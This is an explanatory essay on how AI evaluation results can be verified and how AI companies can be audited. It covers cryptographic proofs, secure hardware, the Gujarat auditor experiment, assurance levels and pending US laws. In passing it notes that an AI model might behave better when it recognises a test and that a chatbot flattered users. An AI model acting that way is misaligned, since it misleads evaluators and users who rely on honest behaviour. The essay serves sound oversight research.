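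Song's alternative is to check random pieces of the calculation the company actually ran, much as election auditors check a sample of ballots. At the default settings, it takes 315 samples to catch a company that gets at least half of the work wrong, but one that gets just under half wrong can pass every time. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth raises the number of samples to 2,073. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a 2026 paper on another sampling method, reports that an older system took 388 seconds to prove a whole calculation by a model with 7 billion weights, while committing to a calculation for later spot checks took about 6 milliseconds. But each spot check discloses a few of the model's weights, so this method keeps less secret than a full zero-knowledge proof.

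Secure hardware avoids most of this mathematics. Some processors can seal off part of a computer so that even its owner cannot read or alter what happens inside, and can sign a statement of which program ran there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the developer sends an encrypted model into the sealed area and the auditor sends encrypted questions and marking code. The computer runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model and the test. Customers can later use the model inside another sealed area, which runs only a model with the same hash.

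Schnabl and colleagues tested the scheme on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without the sealed area and $0.12 on a GPU. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and they expect secure GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

| Method | Largest language model tested | Cost | What stays secret |
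|---|---|---|---|
| Early zero-knowledge proofs (South and colleagues) | 250,000 weights | 46 minutes per token | The model |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion weights | 41–50 times as long as running the model | Very little, so it suits open models |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 400.7 billion weights | 71–93 times as long as reading the prompt | The model |
| Secure hardware (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion weights, compressed | About 48 times the price of a GPU | The model and the test |

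Relying on secure hardware means trusting its maker, which for this prototype was Amazon. Researchers have broken such protections before. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make a false score harder to produce, but it would also give a thief more chances to steal the model, since breaking any one system could leak it.

### What a proven score leaves open

Each of these methods can establish that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but none can establish that the test was good. South and colleagues write that each of their proofs is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A proof would still be valid if the answer key was faulty, or if the model had seen the questions in training or recognised the test.

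The proofs do help with the risk that a company might test one model and sell another, which better tests cannot solve. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge the company to prove which model gave an answer. If the company used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 59 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of those answers. Any update to the weights changes the hash, so the company would need to repeat the test before the score applied to the new version.

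Few customers will check a proof themselves. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The proof may not reassure them either, since Tausch and colleagues found that people didn't trust a financial adviser more when it came with a mathematical proof. As with SOBA's files, the main benefit is that a capable skeptic can check the claim and tell everyone else if it fails.

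### When disclosure lowers trust

Honest disclosure can also reduce trust. Participants in a study by Dalela and colleagues thought less of an election audit after learning how few ballots it would check. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warning about a flattering chatbot lowered people's trust in the chatbot.

Lower trust is a good outcome if the disclosed fact is a good reason to doubt what people had believed. The warning rightly lowered trust because the chatbot did flatter users, but the drop in confidence in the election audit was unwarranted because the sample was large enough.

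A general disclosure policy should be judged by whether it lowers confidence more in unsound systems than in sound ones. Suppose 80% of people trust a sound AI system and 75% trust an unsound one. Developers then have to publish who paid for their tests and what the tests left out, and trust falls to 70% and 30%. Average confidence is lower, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 40, so trust tracks soundness better. If both figures had instead fallen by 20 points, the gap would be unchanged and the policy would only have made people more suspicious. Neither study can show which would happen, because neither compared sound cases with unsound ones.

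In real disputes, one disclosure may bear on several claims to different degrees. The tally sheets that Georgia published gave people a good reason to doubt that its 2020 hand count was complete, but no reason to think that Trump had won. The news that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath was a stronger reason to doubt the benchmark's independence than to doubt o3's score. An organisation that discloses a fault should therefore say which of its conclusions the fault affects, and publish enough evidence for others to check that judgement.

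Disclosure can also put careful developers at a disadvantage. If a careful developer lists the weaknesses of its tests and a careless rival publishes only a score, customers may prefer the rival, and the careful developer will have a reason to disclose less next time. Requiring every developer to complete the same checklist would reduce this disadvantage, because customers could see which questions the rival had left blank.

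## Field evidence on auditors' incentives, and the audit institutions proposed for AI

A checklist that every developer must complete is useful only if someone honest checks the answers. Auditors usually work for the company they are checking, so they have a reason to be lenient. To measure how lenient they are, researchers have to establish the facts independently and compare them with the auditors' reports. A team of economists did this for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat and also tested whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest.

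### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

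About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, known as back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

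Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing the work properly would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors probably never took the measurements. The reforms cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come merely from choosing more honest firms.

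The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The penalties explain this pattern, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

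A rough calculation suggests that a pass under the old system was weak evidence of compliance. In a later survey of plants under that system, about 43% of readings were over the limit. If the same was true during the audits, auditors were passing about two-thirds of the readings that should have failed (29 out of 43). Under the reforms, they passed about 15%.

Plants under the new system were getting cleaner, but their audit results looked worse. Auditors reported 83% of readings within the limit under the old system and 68% under the new one. Anyone who judged the reforms by the audit reports would have thought they were making things worse, and a government that wanted reassuring figures would have kept the old system.

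The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The reforms also probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still skip the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors were not randomly assigned.

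Increasing government inspections had much less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate report on the project, gives preliminary results from another trial, which doubled inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest this was because there were still several steps between an inspection and a penalty.

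Gujarat made random assignment of auditors a statewide policy in 2015, and software now chooses them. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### How far the result applies to AI

AI developers also choose their outside evaluators and control what those evaluators can see. The Gujarat study is strong evidence that such an arrangement can corrupt audits even when auditors can lose their licences for dishonesty. It is much weaker evidence of how large the problem is in AI, where evaluators are often nonprofits and some take no payment from developers.

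Back-checks would be harder to run in AI than in pollution audits, where two laboratories that sample the same waste pipe should get similar readings. Two teams that test the same AI model may disagree because one found a better way to draw out its abilities. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving a second team the same access and asking it to repeat some of the first team's tests exactly before trying its own.

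AI auditing is also much smaller in scale than auditing in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and at least 34 audit firms in each year of the experiment. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one gets checked is 89%. At the same rate, an AI evaluator doing three audits a year would have only a 49% chance of facing any check, so a regulator would need to repeat a larger share of the audits. Random assignment is also less useful with only a few qualified evaluators, and each new one has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

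An honest auditor can still get a misleading reading when the subject knows it is being tested. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day, and an AI model might similarly behave better when it recognises a test. Better incentives for auditors do not solve this problem, but unannounced checks and samples of ordinary use can help.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

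Financial auditors distinguish two kinds of independence. Auditors are independent in fact if they reach their conclusions without bias. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would see no cause to suspect bias. Independence in fact supports actual integrity, while independence in appearance affects perceived integrity.

Gujarat's old audit system looked more trustworthy on paper than it was. Audit teams had to requalify every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Somebody who knew only these safeguards might have trusted the auditors, but the regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

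An evaluation can also be independent even if it doesn't look independent. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, which makes the evaluation look less independent. But according to METR, OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions. If so, the evaluation may have been independent in fact, though outsiders cannot confirm this.

Rules about auditors' fees, shareholdings and job moves address the circumstances that make bias likely, but they can't show whether a particular auditor was biased. Repeating some of the auditor's work can reveal that bias, so back-checks are valuable even when an auditor has no visible conflict of interest.

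### Four levels of assurance

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the fullest plan for auditing AI companies, grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | What auditors still take on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the parts they sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
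| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that they spent three weeks testing a system and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-4 would involve surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think it could help verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

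They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

At the higher levels, auditors examine the whole company, because a company with a safe product can still have dangerous practices elsewhere. A developer might carefully control its public chatbot but give an internal model more powerful tools and fewer safeguards. Even an accurate audit of the chatbot would then give a misleading picture of the company.

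The levels describe how thorough an audit was, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. Customers may easily assume that a "level 3" company is safer than a "level 1" company. Researchers could test this with a survey before regulators put the levels on a public website.

### Expiry, payment and an auditor of auditors

Under the proposal, each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers get access. Auditors would review slow-changing things, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor for changes between reviews. An important change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until auditors had reviewed the change.

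There is no agreement yet on which changes to an AI system should suspend its certificate. If every small update did, people would soon ignore suspensions. But if only a new model did, a company could remove a safeguard and keep its certificate.

Brundage and colleagues argue that making the auditor's fee independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor may still want the next contract. They suggest that insurers, regulators or business customers could pay instead, or that an industry-wide levy could fund audits, but they do not choose between these options because there is little evidence. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

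The evidence from Gujarat supports paying auditors from a central pool, at least when combined with random assignment and back-checks. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they pay for accidents. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to investigate the risk of a catastrophe that would cost far more.

The proposal also includes a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit, the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks.

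### Cost, capacity and capture

The cost looks manageable for the largest developers. If five companies each bought four AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million per audit, they would spend $20 million in total. A start-up might abandon a product rather than pay for even one audit. Regulators can reduce this burden by exempting small companies, but a small company can still build a dangerous model.

A shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. If a law suddenly required many more audits, companies might get quick, shallow ones. Proposed remedies include training academics and having accounting and security firms work with specialists. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many experts have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues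 would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other experts contribute if they disclose their interests.

Government testing faces the same shortage. Commenting on a proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a required check will be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has enough staff and tools to keep up with new models. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. One draft federal bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law and AI. That would pay for about 100 AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimated price, if CAISI could hire enough people to do them.

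Capture happens when the industry comes to control the people who are supposed to check it. Brundage and colleagues propose giving outsiders a significant share of the oversight board's seats, funding the board from several sources and letting more than one government appoint members. These rules would make capture harder but cannot rule it out. They also address capture by a government, which matters because politicians can commission an audit to get the answer they want, as the reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin suggest.

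### Public or private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for patterns in nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. It divides each audit into designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

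Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where a failure could seriously harm outsiders, where the risks were poorly understood, where the evidence was sensitive or expensive to check, and where an industry had only a few large companies. Advanced AI has most of these features. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms, supervised by public bodies, could handle security audits, reviews of company governance and tests that need only ordinary access. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

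The study describes how governments divide the work but does not measure which arrangement works best. An industry might have public auditors because it is dangerous or politically prominent, or because of an old scandal. Public inspectors also will not necessarily succeed where private auditors fail, since doubling government inspections in Gujarat had little effect on pollution.

### What the law requires in December 2026

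None of the main laws in force or about to take effect in the EU, California and New York requires every frontier developer to hire an independent auditor.

| Place | Main duties on frontier developers | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Not required by the AI Act itself, but part of a voluntary code |
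| California | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Not required, though developers must disclose outside evaluators' role |
| New York | Similar duties, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required |

In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that follow the code are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Papakonstantinou and colleagues expected those rules to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

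CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state laws and bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are converging on the same core duty to adopt and publish a safety framework. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing rules set few standards for what a safety policy must contain. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own policy, but a vague policy makes the audit easy to pass.

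OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, though no law requires them to (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

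### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would do the testing | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or public use |
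| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. The government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If a developer releases a new model every three months, many AI test results would be valid for only three months, a sixth of that delay.

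The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on third-party audits, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, like those who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and notes that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. Evaluators who work on site can see decisions as the company makes them, including decisions about models it never releases. They also get to know the people they are checking, so an agency would be wise to rotate them and have others repeat some of their work.

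Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports a version of this idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

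The charge is plausible in general, because large companies can afford audits that would cripple a small rival, and they can help write rules that suit their own methods. But it is weaker against rules that apply only to large companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Such a cut-off protects start-ups but not mid-sized companies trying to catch up.

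Anthropic has also faced the opposite complaint. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft.

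Sacks objects to a plan that might burden competitors, while Hashim objects to a draft that might restrain Anthropic too little. Deciding whether Amodei is sincere would not settle either complaint. It is more useful to ask whether each clause gives the company influence over its own audit. By that standard, the payment rule in the October draft is a weakness, because an evaluator guaranteed this year's fee may still worry about next year's contract. Government evaluators inside the company would be less exposed to that pressure.

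### Judging each design choice twice

An audit system can improve safety, public confidence or both, so each part of its design needs two judgements.

| Design choice | Likely effect on real safety | Likely effect on public confidence | What nobody has measured well |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body selects the auditor | Good, if there are enough qualified auditors | Probably good, but small | Whether people notice who chose the auditor |
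| A common pool pays | Good when combined with back-checks | Probably good, but few people will know | Whether AI evaluators soften findings to keep contracts or access |
| Auditors get deep access | Good, since they can find more faults | Uncertain | Whether evaluators inside companies stay strict |
| Auditors publish failures as well as passes | Good, since outsiders can check and developers have more to lose | Lower at first, but better matched to the facts | Whether people distinguish thorough audits from careless ones |
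| A second team repeats a random sample of audits | Good, if a failed check has consequences | Uncertain, since a small sample may look careless | How often two AI evaluators agree |
| A failed audit blocks or restricts the system | Very good, if the audit is accurate | Uncertain | Whether confidence recovers after a repair |

The case for changing who selects and pays auditors rests mainly on safety, because surveys give mixed evidence on how much people care who does the checking. The experiment in Gujarat did not measure public confidence. Many people may also never learn who paid for an audit.

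Deep access has a similar imbalance. An evaluator who can read internal records may find a fault, and the company may fix it, without customers hearing of either. Customers then have no reason to become more or less confident unless the evaluator can disclose something publicly, such as the number and kind of serious faults the company fixed.

Publishing audit results is the choice most likely to bring public confidence in line with actual safety, but it is also the most likely to embarrass whoever introduces it. Gujarat's figures looked worse when its auditors became more honest. An AI regulator should expect the same and say so beforehand, or critics will treat the first honest reports as evidence that the new audit system has failed. It could also publish results from repeated audits, which would help readers tell whether the AI systems or the auditing had changed.

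A regulator that repeats only one AI audit in five would also need to explain its sampling to the public, because it may face the same complaint as election officials who check a small sample of ballots. The share of audits repeated matters less than whether auditors can predict which ones will be. Gujarat's auditors knew that a visit had a 20% chance of being repeated, but not which visits the engineering colleges would repeat.

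The response to a failed audit probably matters most for safety. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were those most likely to face severe penalties, while extra inspections with only a distant threat of punishment had little effect. An AI audit has no equivalent of a full hand count, but a regulator could keep the system off the market, or limit it to low-risk uses, until a different team had carried out a deeper audit. The regulator would have to publish the failure and the repair together. People who heard only about the failure might go on distrusting a system that had become safe, and publishing only the final pass would teach other developers that failing has few consequences.
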